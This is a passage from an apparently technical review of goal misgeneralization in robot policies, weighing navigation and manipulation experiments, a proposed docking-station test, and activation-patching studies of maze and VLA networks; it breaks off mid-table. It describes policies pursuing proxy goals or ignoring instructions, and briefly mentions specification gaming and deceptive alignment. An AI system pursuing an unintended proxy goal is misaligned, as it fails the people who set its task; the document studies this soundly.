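Of the navigation results, this is the closest to the mouse that goes to the corner, since the learning method is the same and the robot seems to travel to a specific wrong place. But the evidence for where it went is only episode lengths and a few example paths. A tally of the rooms where the robot stopped would be much better evidence, like a record of which object a robot arm reaches for first.

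The robot may also have had the right goal but been bad at recognizing kitchens, since a kitchen is a sensible place to look for a fridge. In that case, it should have moved on to the next room after searching the red room and finding no fridge. The short episodes suggest that it often didn't. All of this happened in a simulator with very accurate movement, where a 25 cm step was typically off by about 5 mm.

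### A physical robot that mostly ignored its instructions

In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 645 navigation trials with a physical robot, a wheeled Kobuki base with a single forward-facing camera. They gave it 27 instructions, such as "Move to the orange chair", in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials per instruction. The trials covered five systems, and only 135 tested the VLA trained on the recordings without the extra examples that the researchers had devised as a remedy.

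The recordings came from a collection of datasets of robots driving through buildings and outdoor areas. The recordings had no written instructions, so the researchers had a vision-language model describe each drive afterwards and used the description as the instruction. In most drives, the robot does the obvious thing for its surroundings, such as following a corridor, so the action can be predicted from the image alone.

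Glossop and colleagues express the value of the instruction as I(a; ℓ | o), the mutual information between the action a and the instruction ℓ when the policy already has the observation o. If the robot always drives straight on from a given view, there is no uncertainty to remove, and the quantity is zero however accurate the instruction is. A policy that ignores the words then loses nothing in training. They also give a lower bound:

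I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(ℓᵃ | o) − H(ℓᵃ | ℓ, o)

Here ℓᵃ is a simple command that summarizes the action, such as "turn left". The first term grows when robots act differently from the same view, and the second shrinks when the instruction identifies the action they took. If half the drives turn left at a junction, half turn right, and the instruction always identifies the turn, the bound is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so the instruction helps predict the action.

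Writing the instructions after the fact, to describe what the robot did, creates an unintended proxy. A policy can ignore the instructions, do what robots usually do in that place, and still match nearly every recording. When 11 people checked a sample of the instructions, they judged only about 60% accurate, which further weakens the incentive in training to follow them.

The untreated VLA succeeded in 23 of its 135 trials, or 17%. It succeeded in 7 of 45 trials that required reaching an object, 2 of 45 that required moving continuously along or between things, and 14 of 45 that required positioning itself relative to something or choosing between similar objects. According to Glossop and colleagues, it had strong navigation capabilities but tended towards generic driving and largely ignored the language. They add that skill at avoiding collisions could cause failure, since a robot that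 steers around every chair can't reach the orange chair it was sent to.

If that description is right, in many of the failures the robot travelled competently to the wrong place. The published counts can't confirm this, because they record only whether the robot succeeded, not where it ended up. For instructions other than reaching an object, a collision also counted as a failure, so some of those 74 failures may have been accidents.

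Ten of the 23 successes came from two instructions, to move to the left of a pillar and to move to its right. The policy succeeded in all five trials of each. The wording apparently made some difference there, because a policy that ignored it would have gone the same way both times, unless the robot started from different places. On the remaining 25 instructions, the policy succeeded in 13 of 125 trials.

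Glossop and colleagues also tested an untreated VLA on a WidowX arm with distracting objects on the table. The arm put a mushroom on a plate in 8 of 10 trials when told to, but failed all ten trials with the pot and all ten with the cloth. Without the distractors, it had succeeded with the pot in 8 of 10. They report that the arm often wavered between plausible actions, which is neither a competent wrong choice nor a simple lack of skill, although the success rates alone could also reflect a fixed preference for the plate.

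### Places that look alike

A robot can also go to the wrong place because it mistakes one place for another. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five navigation models on physical robots. The models had learned by imitation, and each followed a series of photographs taken along a route. On one 20 m route, a four-legged Spot robot had to leave through one door, pass two open doors on the left and enter the third. Spot's built-in controller prevented collisions, so they could not cause failures.

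The average distance left to the goal ranged from 0.9 m for a model called GNM to 11.2 m for NaviBridger, even though NaviBridger had driven 31 m on average. Guerrier and colleagues attribute such failures to confusion between similar-looking places. An average distance doesn't show which door a robot went through, but a robot that mistook the second door for the third would have the right goal and a wrong estimate of its position. On video, it would look just like a robot that had learned to prefer the second door.

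On a tracked robot without Spot's protection, three of the five models failed to avoid collisions even on a straight run of less than 4 m to a cardboard box.

### What randomization removes and what it leaves

Developers who train a policy in a simulator can change the world between episodes, which is much harder with recordings of real robots. Domain randomization randomly varies the simulator during training, so that the real world resembles one more variation. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) varied textures, lights, camera positions, image noise and the objects on a table. The survey *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2020) distinguishes this visual randomization from dynamics randomization, which varies how things move. *SimVLA* (2026), a system for kitchen robots, uses both. It draws object colours from the whole range,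 object masses from 100 to 500 g and the robot's starting rotation from the full circle.

Visual randomization during training can greatly improve a policy's performance in scenes that look unfamiliar. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) reports that humanoid door-opening policies trained with varied materials and lighting succeeded in 81–86% of trials in such scenes, compared with 5–20% for policies trained without visual variation.

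Most of these changes are irrelevant to the task, because the robot should open a door the same way whatever its colour. Training on them breaks proxies that depend on appearance, and Hoftijzer and colleagues accept that ordinary randomization might well have stopped their robot from following wall colours. But randomization doesn't help with a proxy that holds in every variation. They give the example of ProcTHOR, the simulator that generated their houses, which can randomize colours and textures but always places certain small objects on larger ones, such as a pen on a desk. A robot might learn to find pens only when they lie on desks, and randomizing colours and textures would not reveal this.

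*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formalizes this point. It calls a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Such levels never penalize a policy for pursuing the proxy well. If a simulator varies everything except the location of the goal, all its levels are non-distinguishing for the proxy of going to that location.

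A few training levels in which following the proxy reduces reward may not be enough to keep a policy from learning the proxy. If such levels make up a share α of training and total reward is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a policy that always follows the proxy loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore settle on that policy whenever α ≤ ε. In grid-world experiments with domain randomization, the mouse kept seeking the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The keys-and-chests task needed about the same share. About 1% was enough when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, so one task's figure is a poor guide to another's.

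A policy can also learn a skill that works only in its simulator. The Habitat simulator has a setting that lets a robot slide along a wall after hitting it. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, trained policies by reinforcement learning with and without this setting. One design reached 83.2% success with sliding enabled in both training and testing, and 44.6% with it disabled in both. A physical robot that relied on sliding would get stuck against the wall, and this capability failure could make it hard to tell what goal the robot had learned.

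### A proposed experiment with a docking station

The following experiment is a proposal. Researchers would train a wheeled robot in a simulated copy of a rectangular room, 4 by 6 m. The policy would receive only camera images and earn a reward for reaching a docking station, which would always stand in the north-east corner. The researchers would then run the policy on a physical robot in the real room, with the dock in the south-west corner.

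The simulated copy would not take long to make. In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues scanned a room with a phone in 20 to 30 minutes and turned the scan into a simulated scene in one to two hours. Success rates in their reconstructed rooms correlated strongly with a physical robot's (0.87 to 0.97), although their robot had many different goals in each room.

Unlike the mouse, this robot doesn't see the room from above. It can learn "go to the north-east corner" only if something identifies that corner. Opposite corners of a bare rectangular room have the same shape, so randomizing the wall textures could accidentally remove the proxy. The room therefore needs a fixed landmark, such as a door next to the dock.

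| What varies in training | Proxy it breaks | Effect on "go to the north-east corner" |
|---|---|---|
| Wall textures and lighting | Colour of the wall behind the dock | None, if the door still identifies the corner |
| Friction, weight and motor strength | A memorized series of wheel commands | None |
| Starting position and heading | A memorized route | None |
| Colour and shape of the dock | One particular look of the dock | May strengthen it, because the dock becomes harder to recognize |
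| Position of the door | "Go to the door" | Breaks it, although "go to some corner" survives |
| Position of the dock | Any fixed location | Breaks it |

To reproduce the maze experiment, researchers would keep the door and the dock in place during training and vary everything else. Moving the dock in the test would show whether the robot had learned to go to the dock's usual location instead of to the dock itself. Moving the door in a separate test would show whether the robot was heading for the door or using the shape of the room.

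Localization error would make it harder to tell which position the robot was aiming for. Suppose the robot's stopping points scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 50 cm along the line between the dock's old and new positions. If the dock has moved only 50 cm, about 31% of the stops will be nearer the other position, compared with about 0.1% if it has moved 3 m.

Distance doesn't help if the robot confuses one corner with another, as the navigation models may have confused doors. A robot seeking the north-east corner might go to the south-west one by mistake and find the dock there, and the trial would count as a success. Placing the dock halfway along a wall in some trials would reduce this problem. The researchers should also measure the robot's position with an external tracker that the policy can't use, as Kumar and colleagues did, so that the robot's own errors don't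 distort the record.

The most important control is a second policy, trained the same way but with the dock in random places. If this second policy reaches the moved dock on the same robot while the first drives to the empty corner, poor motors or a poor camera can't explain the difference. If both policies wander or get stuck, the result is a capability failure and gives little evidence about goals.

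The researchers should also run the first policy in the simulator with the dock moved. If it goes to the old corner there but wanders on the physical robot, the transfer has damaged its skill and made the wrong goal harder to detect. Some physical trials should have no dock, to show where the robot goes without one. In others, the robot should start a metre from the moved dock and facing it, so that the right action is easy. A robot that turned away from a dock it could see and drove smoothly across the room to an empty corner would be about as clear a case of goal misgeneralization as the CoinRun agent.

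Because training takes place in simulation, the researchers could train ten policies with different random seeds and give each a few physical trials. The result would then not depend on a single training run, unlike the results of most of the experiments with physical arms.

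## When noise and weak motor skill produce plain failure

The docking-station experiment would reveal the robot's goal only if the robot could still drive well after the dock had moved. Many robot policies lose the skill they need in new conditions, or never had it. The robots jitter in place, miss their grip by a centimetre or drift off course, and an observer cannot tell what goal they are pursuing. Goal misgeneralization requires skills that survive the change, so such failures are the main evidence that the game results do not transfer easily to robots.

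### A policy that never learned to start

In a recording of smooth movement, the robot's joint positions are almost enough to predict the next action, since an arm that is swinging left will usually still be swinging left a fraction of a second later. Suppose a 10-second demonstration contains 500 actions, and the arm starts, stops or turns at 10 of them. A policy that simply continues the current motion gets the other 490 right, or 98%. But when the robot runs on its own, it begins at rest, so this policy keeps it still.

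A team in the BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge, a Stanford competition in which simulated robots do household chores, believes that its humanoid learned this shortcut. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a forum post by a team member at the University of Toronto, reports that the policy predicted the actions in held-out recordings very accurately, yet the robot mostly jittered in place, with an occasional violent jerk. The team then hid the joint positions during training, at first 60% of the time, so that the policy had to use the cameras. Even with this fix, the robot's final score was only 1.78%. The post gives no success rates from just before and after the change, so the diagnosis rests on the team's judgment.

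The underlying problem, causal confusion, has been familiar for years. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described it, and *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) still cites that paper when discussing shortcuts in robot learning. Causal confusion means that a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what prompts it. For example, a car might have a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings, the light reliably predicts that the driver will still be braking a moment later. A network that learns to brake only when the light is on will never start braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

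The forum post describes the robot's behaviour as specification gaming and compares it to deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to have the intended goal. Under the definitions used for the games, however, the behaviour is a capability failure, even though a proxy caused it. In training, the robot's current motion coincided with the right action, much as the right-hand end of the level coincided with the coin. But the CoinRun agent can follow "move right" from any position, whereas a stationary robot that follows "carry on" stays still. Shortcut learning can therefore leave a policy without any goal that an observer could recognize, so evidence of a shortcut is not by itself evidence of goal misgeneralization.

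The same team found that some incoherent behaviour came from how the robot executed its plans. At first the policy made a new plan at every time step and averaged it with recent ones. Halfway through a doorway, it might treat the door as closed, try to open it again and collide with it. When the team had the robot carry out 50 actions, about two seconds of movement, before planning again, success on navigation tasks rose from roughly 30% to 100%. In another error, the robot carried a box to the garage and left without putting it down. The team attributes this to the policy having no memory of what it was in the middle of doing, though on video it could look as if the robot had learned to visit the garage.

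### Small errors and noisy images

Cloned policies are also prone to covariate shift, which the game agents largely avoided. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) describes this as a small error taking the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes a larger error. A policy with a 1% chance of straying at each step would get through 100 steps without straying only 37% of the time. Agents that learn by reinforcement, as the CoinRun agents did, practise in the situations that their own mistakes create, but a policy that has only copied good demonstrations has had no practice at recovering.

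Noisy images seem to matter less than one might expect. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) tested three VLAs under 15 kinds of change in a realistic simulator, whose results correlated strongly with those from a physical robot in nearly 800 pairs of trials. Blur and contrast had the smallest effect, and lighting the second smallest. Unfamiliar objects had the largest effect, followed by new object positions.

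Too little training can also produce plain failure, even when perception is free of noise. Kowshik and colleagues trained a small policy on one demonstration of each of ten simulated tasks and gave it the exact position of every object instead of camera images. It never succeeded at any of the tasks.

### How physical failures divide

Zhang and colleagues used a physical two-armed ALOHA robot to compare four policies on four tasks: cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. They ran further tests with coloured cubes in a simulator. They then sorted 180 failures from both settings by the earliest error that led to each one.

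| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Missed or poor grasp | 32% |
| Release at the wrong moment or place | 18% |
| Drift off course | 15% |
| Behaviour that doesn't match the instruction | 10% |
| Error in perceiving position or depth | 9% |
| Poor timing between planning and movement | 6% |
| Misunderstood language | 6% |
| Other | about 4% |

Wrong goals could explain the failures to match the instruction and perhaps those from misunderstood language, which together make up 16% of failures. Problems with grasping, release and drift make up 65%. Each failure was sorted by its earliest error, so an arm that reached for the wrong object and then fumbled would count as having ignored its instruction.

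The shares are still a poor guide to how often robots in general pursue wrong goals. They mix physical with simulated trials and familiar with unfamiliar conditions. The 180 cases are also only a sample of the failures, since the published success rates imply about 500 physical failures in familiar conditions alone. More importantly, the tests offered few chances to do the wrong task. Folding shorts involves one garment, and two of the four policies, including ACT, which takes no instruction, were trained on a single task at a time.

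A few failures did look like the robot was pursuing the wrong goal. In one physical trial, a robot told to put the sponge in the pot began its dish-cleaning routine instead. Both tasks use the sponge, so this failure resembles those of the simulated arms that fell back on a familiar task, but it is a single example.

The two weakest VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, show the opposite pattern. When the researchers moved the objects, both succeeded in less than 7% of trials on average. Yet the gripper reached roughly the right place about 80% of the time, and it often missed the grasp by less than a centimetre. If the trials were scored by the first reach, these arms would mostly be counted as having the right target.

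Some physical robots keep most of their skill when objects move. π0 succeeded in 72% of familiar trials, 67% of trials with objects in new positions, and 59% when the objects were new as well. Under the same changes, ACT fell from 48% to 18% and then to 6%. Small differences in these figures are unreliable because some of the published rates, such as 87%, are impossible with the stated 50 trials per task. But the gap between π0 and ACT is large, so how much skill a robot loses in new conditions depends heavily on the policy.

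One simulated test separates motor skill from choice of object unusually well. π0 picked up a blue cube in about 75% of trials when that was the whole instruction, but in only about 35% when the instruction was to put the blue cube on the red one. Both tasks should begin with the same movement, so a general inability to grasp the cube can't explain the drop. The arm may have gone for the red cube or hesitated between the two.

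### Grasping at an empty place

Some trials are hard to assign to either kind of failure. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) told a simulated arm to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, then removed the bottle. The arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put the bottle back and replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm made almost the same movement and picked up the dressing. They describe these trials as examples, without giving counts, and conclude that the policies had memorized movements instead of understanding the task.

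The arm's grasp at empty space resembles the mouse's run to the empty corner, but the mouse's maze still had cheese elsewhere. The arm's instructed task had become impossible, so no correct action was available to it. The trial shows that the arm would reach for a place without seeing its target there, but it can't show that the arm would have ignored the bottle if the bottle had been visible somewhere else.

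The nonsense instruction poses a different problem because it expresses no intended goal. An arm that responds by doing the usual task in a familiar scene is skilled, and its behaviour is arguably a sensible default. The result is evidence that the words had little influence, which fits Fang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 still completed about half of its LIBERO tasks with no instruction. It is evidence of goal misgeneralization only when combined with trials in which the arm is given a meaningful instruction to do something else.

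The clearest candidate is a third trial, in which Zhou and colleagues replaced the dressing with a can of soup and the arm grasped the soup. They interpret this too as a replayed movement. Chen and colleagues' nine trials suggest otherwise, since their arm followed a substituted object when it was moved by 10 cm. Both results are possible if a policy can adjust its aim only over a limited range. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, the success of OpenVLA and π0 collapsed once an object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units (probably metres), while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. An arm with such a policy can competently pursue the wrong object within its range, but it reaches for the old position and achieves nothing when the object is moved farther.

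### From 89% to zero

Kowshik and colleagues found an even sharper drop. They gave π0.5 one demonstration of each simulated task, then let it practise by reinforcement learning. During practice, the original policy stayed fixed while a small added network learned to correct its actions. On five of the tasks, practice raised average success from 39% to 89%. When two objects swapped starting positions, the versions from before and after practice each failed all 750 trials (50 per task in each of three training runs).

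The zeros don't show how the arms failed. Kowshik and colleagues attribute them to layouts that differed too much from any in training. Their tests with smaller changes support this explanation. On three tasks, they moved the target objects by a random amount up to a set limit.

| Limit on displacement | One demonstration | One demonstration plus practice | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10% | 64% | 79% |
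| 10 cm | 6% | 36% | 63% |
| 20 cm | 2% | 14% | 25% |

The practised policy had succeeded in about 86% of trials on these tasks with the objects in their usual places. Its success rate fell gradually as the objects were moved farther, as one would expect if its skill weakened away from familiar positions. Only one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, appears in both sets of tests. On that task, success after practice fell from 76% to 49%, 23% and 3% as the displacement grew, so a swap that moved the objects 20 cm or more would bring success close to zero whatever goal the policy had learned.

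However, some of the 750 failures may have come from pursuing the wrong target. After a similar swap in Chen and colleagues' simulated trials, π0.5 usually carried out its original task.

Failures in familiar conditions were easier to interpret. After one demonstration, the arm often approached the right object and attempted the steps in the right order but had trouble with contact, alignment and grasping. Practice also helped on a physical two-armed robot, where five to six hours of reinforcement learning raised success from 27% to 80% in placing a knife and a toy donut on a plate, and from 40% to 67% in sorting two blocks, with 15 trials per figure. These robots seem to have needed better control rather than a different goal.

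### What happens as motor skill improves

Weak motor skill hides wrong goals and also limits their consequences, because a robot that can't finish the wrong task does less damage, although it may still knock things over. Better motor skill should therefore reveal wrong goals that robots already have and also make the consequences worse. If the share of tasks a robot can complete rises from 30% to 95%, its rate of choosing the wrong target must fall by about two thirds to keep the number of completed wrong tasks constant.

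Both predictions assume that a robot keeps choosing the same target as its skill improves. But the training that makes it more skilful could also correct its goal or strengthen the wrong one.

Sedlacek and colleagues provide direct evidence that weak skill makes tests less informative. They left GR00T N1.5 out of their discussion of generalization because it made so little progress even in ordinary conditions that further changes revealed little. They scored each trial by stages, such as reaching, grasping and lifting the right object. This scoring gives a clumsy robot credit for a good start, but it gives the same low score to an arm that neatly puts away the wrong object and an arm that never moves.

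Comparisons between models, such as π0 and SmolVLA in Gerigk and colleagues' simulated tests, suggest that skill can make wrong goals more visible. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that π0, the most capable policy they tested, sometimes failed to follow instructions with several steps, while the weaker VLAs mostly missed their grasps. But these models also differ in architecture and training data, so skill may not be the cause.

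Kowshik and colleagues' experiment is a cleaner comparison because it tests the same policy before and after practice. The policy's success in familiar layouts more than doubled, but its success with swapped objects stayed at zero. Practice was unlikely to correct a wrong goal, because the objects always started in or near the same places, and the policy earned the same reward whether it had learned to pick up the butter or whatever stood in the butter's place. An arm can therefore become much more reliable without getting any better at a task that requires a different choice. The results don't show whether this arm became better at the wrong task, since nobody reported which object it reached for.

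Broader training may help more than repeated practice in one layout. Zhou and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials in one group of tasks with changed positions, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none. They attribute π0.5's advantage to a larger architecture and more varied data. The advantage may come from better aim, better choice of target or both.

*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* also reports that, after the BEHAVIOR-1K team trained its policy on 22 household tasks, the robot began to back up, turn and try again when a grasp failed, although no demonstration contained such a retry. A robot that did this with the wrong cup would complete the wrong task more often, but its error would be much easier to diagnose, since repeated attempts to grasp the same cup are hard to mistake for a slip.

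## Evidence from inside the networks

A robot that keeps reaching for the same wrong cup may be pursuing a goal, or it may have a fixed habit that happens to end at that cup, and the two would look much the same. Either would count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, but the difference matters for predicting what the robot will do in a new situation. If one part of the network represents a target and the rest steers towards it, changing that part should redirect the robot without damaging its skill.

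Researchers look for such parts in a network's activations, the numbers that its units produce as it processes an input. The basic method is activation patching, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) sets out for VLAs. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, called clean and corrupted, that differ in one chosen respect. In a further run on the corrupted input, the researcher overwrites the activation at some layer ℓ with the one saved from the clean run. The effect is

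AcP(ℓ) = M(a_ℓ ← a_ℓ^clean) − M(a_ℓ^corrupt)

where M is a score of the network's output. If the score changes a lot, the output depends on something in those activations. That something could be a goal, but it could also be the sight of an object or a nearly finished movement.

### A mouse with more than one goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. Each of the 15 networks was trained with the cheese in a top-right region of a different size, and the paper mostly studies the one whose region was 5 by 5 squares. That network often went after cheese elsewhere in the maze, but networks trained with a region only one or two squares across did not.

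To find out what determined whether the mouse went to the cheese or the corner, the researchers collected 5,239 runs in which the routes to the two split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used only three distances correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was near the corner, a few steps from the square where the routes split, or close to that square in a straight line.

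Mini and colleagues speak of several goals that depend on context because the same network can go to either the cheese or the corner, and features of the maze help determine which. One of these features is the straight-line distance to the cheese, which suggests that nearby cheese triggers the pursuit. If the mouse instead had a single goal that valued both cheese and corner and discounted distant cheese for the effort of reaching it, only the number of steps would matter, since it can't walk through walls. The evidence for a trigger is modest, because leaving straight-line distance out of the predictive model lowers its accuracy only to 81.7%.

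About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers inspected these grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that track its position. They then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of cases when the two mazes had the cheese in different places, but in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse's moves mainly, though not only, through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

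In the simplest edit, Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to +5.5, at a grid point corresponding to another part of the maze. The mouse often went there instead of to the real cheese. It still found its way through the maze, so the edit seems to have changed its destination but not its ability to navigate.

This control was only partial. The researchers measured it as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to a square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 after the edit to one channel and 0.695 after an edit to all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the mouse's usual route to the corner.

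In another test, the researchers computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The subtraction often had the same result as hiding the cheese from view, so it may have changed what the mouse perceived rather than how strongly the cheese attracted it.

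The 11 channels also track the intended goal, and Mini and colleagues did not identify matching channels for the unintended one, the top-right corner. They took the difference between the network's activations for a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and its activations for the original maze. Adding this difference could draw the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. The study therefore gives a clearer picture of the intended goal than of the unintended one.

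### Cue against instruction in a VLA

The maze network has 3.5 million parameters, while SmolVLA has 450 million and π0.5 about 3 billion. Researchers have mostly studied larger pieces of the computation in these robot policies. Gerigk and colleagues concentrated on the internal state from which a VLA produces its movements, and tested whether that state is closer to the instructed task or to the task that matches the planted cue. Their measure, the action margin, needs only the first images of the training demonstrations, so the robot doesn't have to move:

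m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

Here x is a crossed input, such as the instruction for task A with the camera angle of task B, and h(x) is the resulting state. The reference c_task is the average state for task A with its usual camera angle, and c_cue is the average for task B with its usual angle. The double bars denote distance. If the references are 10 units apart, a state 8 units from c_task and 4 from c_cue has a margin of (8 − 4)/10 = 0.4, which is positive because the state is closer to the cue reference. A state 3 units from c_task and 9 from c_cue has a margin of −0.6, which is negative because it is closer to the instruction reference.

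Gerigk and colleagues compared this margin with the shortcut rate in their simulated camera-angle test, using seven models and three gaps between the angles. Across the 21 combinations, Kendall's τ was 0.83, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 that they are unrelated. Without ties, the margin and the shortcut rate would put more than nine in ten pairs of combinations in the same order. The agreement is close, although the combinations are not independent, since each model appears three times and several of the models are variants of SmolVLA.

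The correlation is important because the margin alone could be misleading. A state might be near c_cue only because it still contains information about the image, regardless of the movement that follows. The margin also can't be used to detect a capability failure. A state 40 units from both references resembles neither task, but it scores 0, the same as a state exactly halfway between them.

The researchers then used the margin to trace how the cue enters the network. In a VLA, the part that produces movements reads from the image and the instruction through attention. An attention knockout blocks one of these sources at one layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If the margin is 0.4 normally and 0.1 with the image blocked, then reading the image at that layer shifted the state towards the cue by 0.3.

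In all three models tested this way (π0, SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1), the image pushed the state towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled the state back towards the right task in later layers. In the models prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or even in the wrong direction.

SmolVLA's behaviour in the crossed test did not show whether it had any target. The knockouts suggest that the instruction selected the right task but that the arm failed to carry it out. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the first ten images of each demonstration, not from where the gripper went.

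A related measure, language share, compares the influence of the words with that of the cue. Switching the instruction while the image stays the same moves the average state by some amount S_L along the line between the two references. Switching the cue while the instruction stays the same moves it by S_V. Then

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

If the instruction moves the state by 2 units and the cue moves it by 6, the instruction's share of the total movement is 0.25. Ordinary training on the paired recordings did not raise this share enough to prevent shortcuts, and sometimes lowered it. Models with earlier robot training started with a higher share.

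However, a high share does not guarantee that a model will follow instructions. When Gerigk and colleagues penalized attention to images during training, the share rose above 90% in every model they evaluated, but π0 still followed the cue in 68% of crossed trials and π0.5 in 79%.

### Replacing the state that the arm acts on

Chen and colleagues intervened while a simulated arm was moving. In π0.5, the vision-language model turns the image and instruction into a stored state, which the movement component reads whenever it plans. Their behavioural tests had shown that changing the instruction could make the arm switch to another familiar task, so they checked whether the stored state already reflected the wrong task.

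They took 45 such runs from LIBERO-Goal. For each one, they paired the same image with each of the ten familiar instructions and ranked the resulting states by their similarity to the state under the changed instruction. The task the arm performed came first in 34 of the 45 runs and in the top three in 43. Ranking the instructions by wording alone put it first in 22 runs, and guessing would put it first in four or five. The state therefore contains information about the arm's choice beyond shared words.

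To test whether the state also causes the choice, they used 50 ordered pairs of tasks from LIBERO-Object in which the first task's scene also contained the second task's object. The arm started the first task as usual, but every time the policy planned a movement, the researchers replaced its state with one computed from the second task's instruction and opening image. They did the same with the equivalent features in GR00T-N1.7. They ran each pair four times with the replacement and four times without it.

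| Outcome | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ended nearer the second task's object, state replaced | 109/200 | 121/200 |
| Ended nearer the second task's object, own state kept | 0/200 | 0/200 |
| Completed the first task, own state kept | 200/200 | 200/200 |
| Completed the first task, state replaced | 0/200 | 0/200 |
| Completed the second task, state replaced | 0/200 | 0/200 |

Runs of the same pair usually had the same outcome. For π0.5, the arm ended nearer the second object in all four runs for 25 of the 50 pairs and in none of the four for 21. So the 200 runs are more like 50 independent observations, but chance still can't explain the contrast with the controls. Of the 19 pairs that failed in every run with GR00T-N1.7, 14 also failed in every run with π0.5, so something about those scenes or tasks probably made the arm hard to redirect.

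The arm may have failed to finish the second task because the substituted state never changed. That state came from a single opening image, so it could not reflect where the gripper and the objects were as the arm moved. The lack of completions is therefore only weak evidence that the state contained no goal. But without any completions, the experiment did not show the arm using its skills to achieve the new target.

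The substituted state also carried visual information from the second task's image, so the arm may have moved towards where the object appeared in that image, regardless of the instruction. In a separate test of a single planned movement, Chen and colleagues kept the image fixed and changed only the instruction used to compute the substituted state. The resulting change in the plan was closer in direction to the expert movement for the substituted task than to the expert movements for other tasks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 compared with 0.18 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

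A similar effect appeared in recorded images from the physical UR5e. Swapping the instruction's part of the state redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, compared with about one fifth for the image's part. The instruction clearly influences which target these policies select, but no arm carried out the altered plan in either of these tests.

### A target object or a memorized place

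Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested whether a policy's activations represented an object or the arm's path to the object's usual place. They recorded activations during a successful run of one task, then wrote them into two late layers of the component that produces movements while the policy performed another task in a different scene. The arm should move to the object's new position if the activations represented the object, or retrace its earlier path if they represented the path.

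π0.5 followed the recorded path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The figures were only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, so the effect is far from universal. Grant and colleagues conclude that the injected activations represent a movement tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why VLAs fail when objects move.

The second conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Late layers are close to the output, so overwriting them at every step is similar to overwriting the motor commands. The arm would retrace the old path even if earlier layers normally selected an object and computed how to reach it.

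Grant and colleagues also tested a physical UR10e arm. Replaying recorded activations made the arm do the task they had selected instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 runs in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. It never did so without the replay or with a random change to its activations. When they moved the original object 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 runs, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed its gripper on nothing.

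By contrast, in behavioural tests by Chen and colleagues, an unaltered π0.5 followed a wrong object that had moved 10 cm. The two results are compatible because a policy normally updates its activations from live images, and the replay prevents this.

Other work on physical arms has changed how a robot moves more than what it pursues. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) searched for units associated with words such as "slow" and "up". In simulation, activating "fast" units in OpenVLA made the arm move about 28% farther on average than activating "slow" ones. They used the same method to steer the speed and height of a physical UR5 arm's movements. They also found that π0 retained many of the word meanings its vision-language model had learned before robot training. A policy may therefore represent a concept without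 using it to select a task.

Grant and colleagues note that Swann and others changed which object a physical robot chose by adjusting features inside π0.5. They object that such an experiment can't separate the effect of an object from that of its place, because the two went together in everything the network learned. The same problem arises in the game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

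### How close each intervention comes to a goal

| Intervention | What changed | What moved | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues | One activation in a channel that tracks the cheese | The mouse, often to the matching part of the maze | The network holds a location that steers a working skill |
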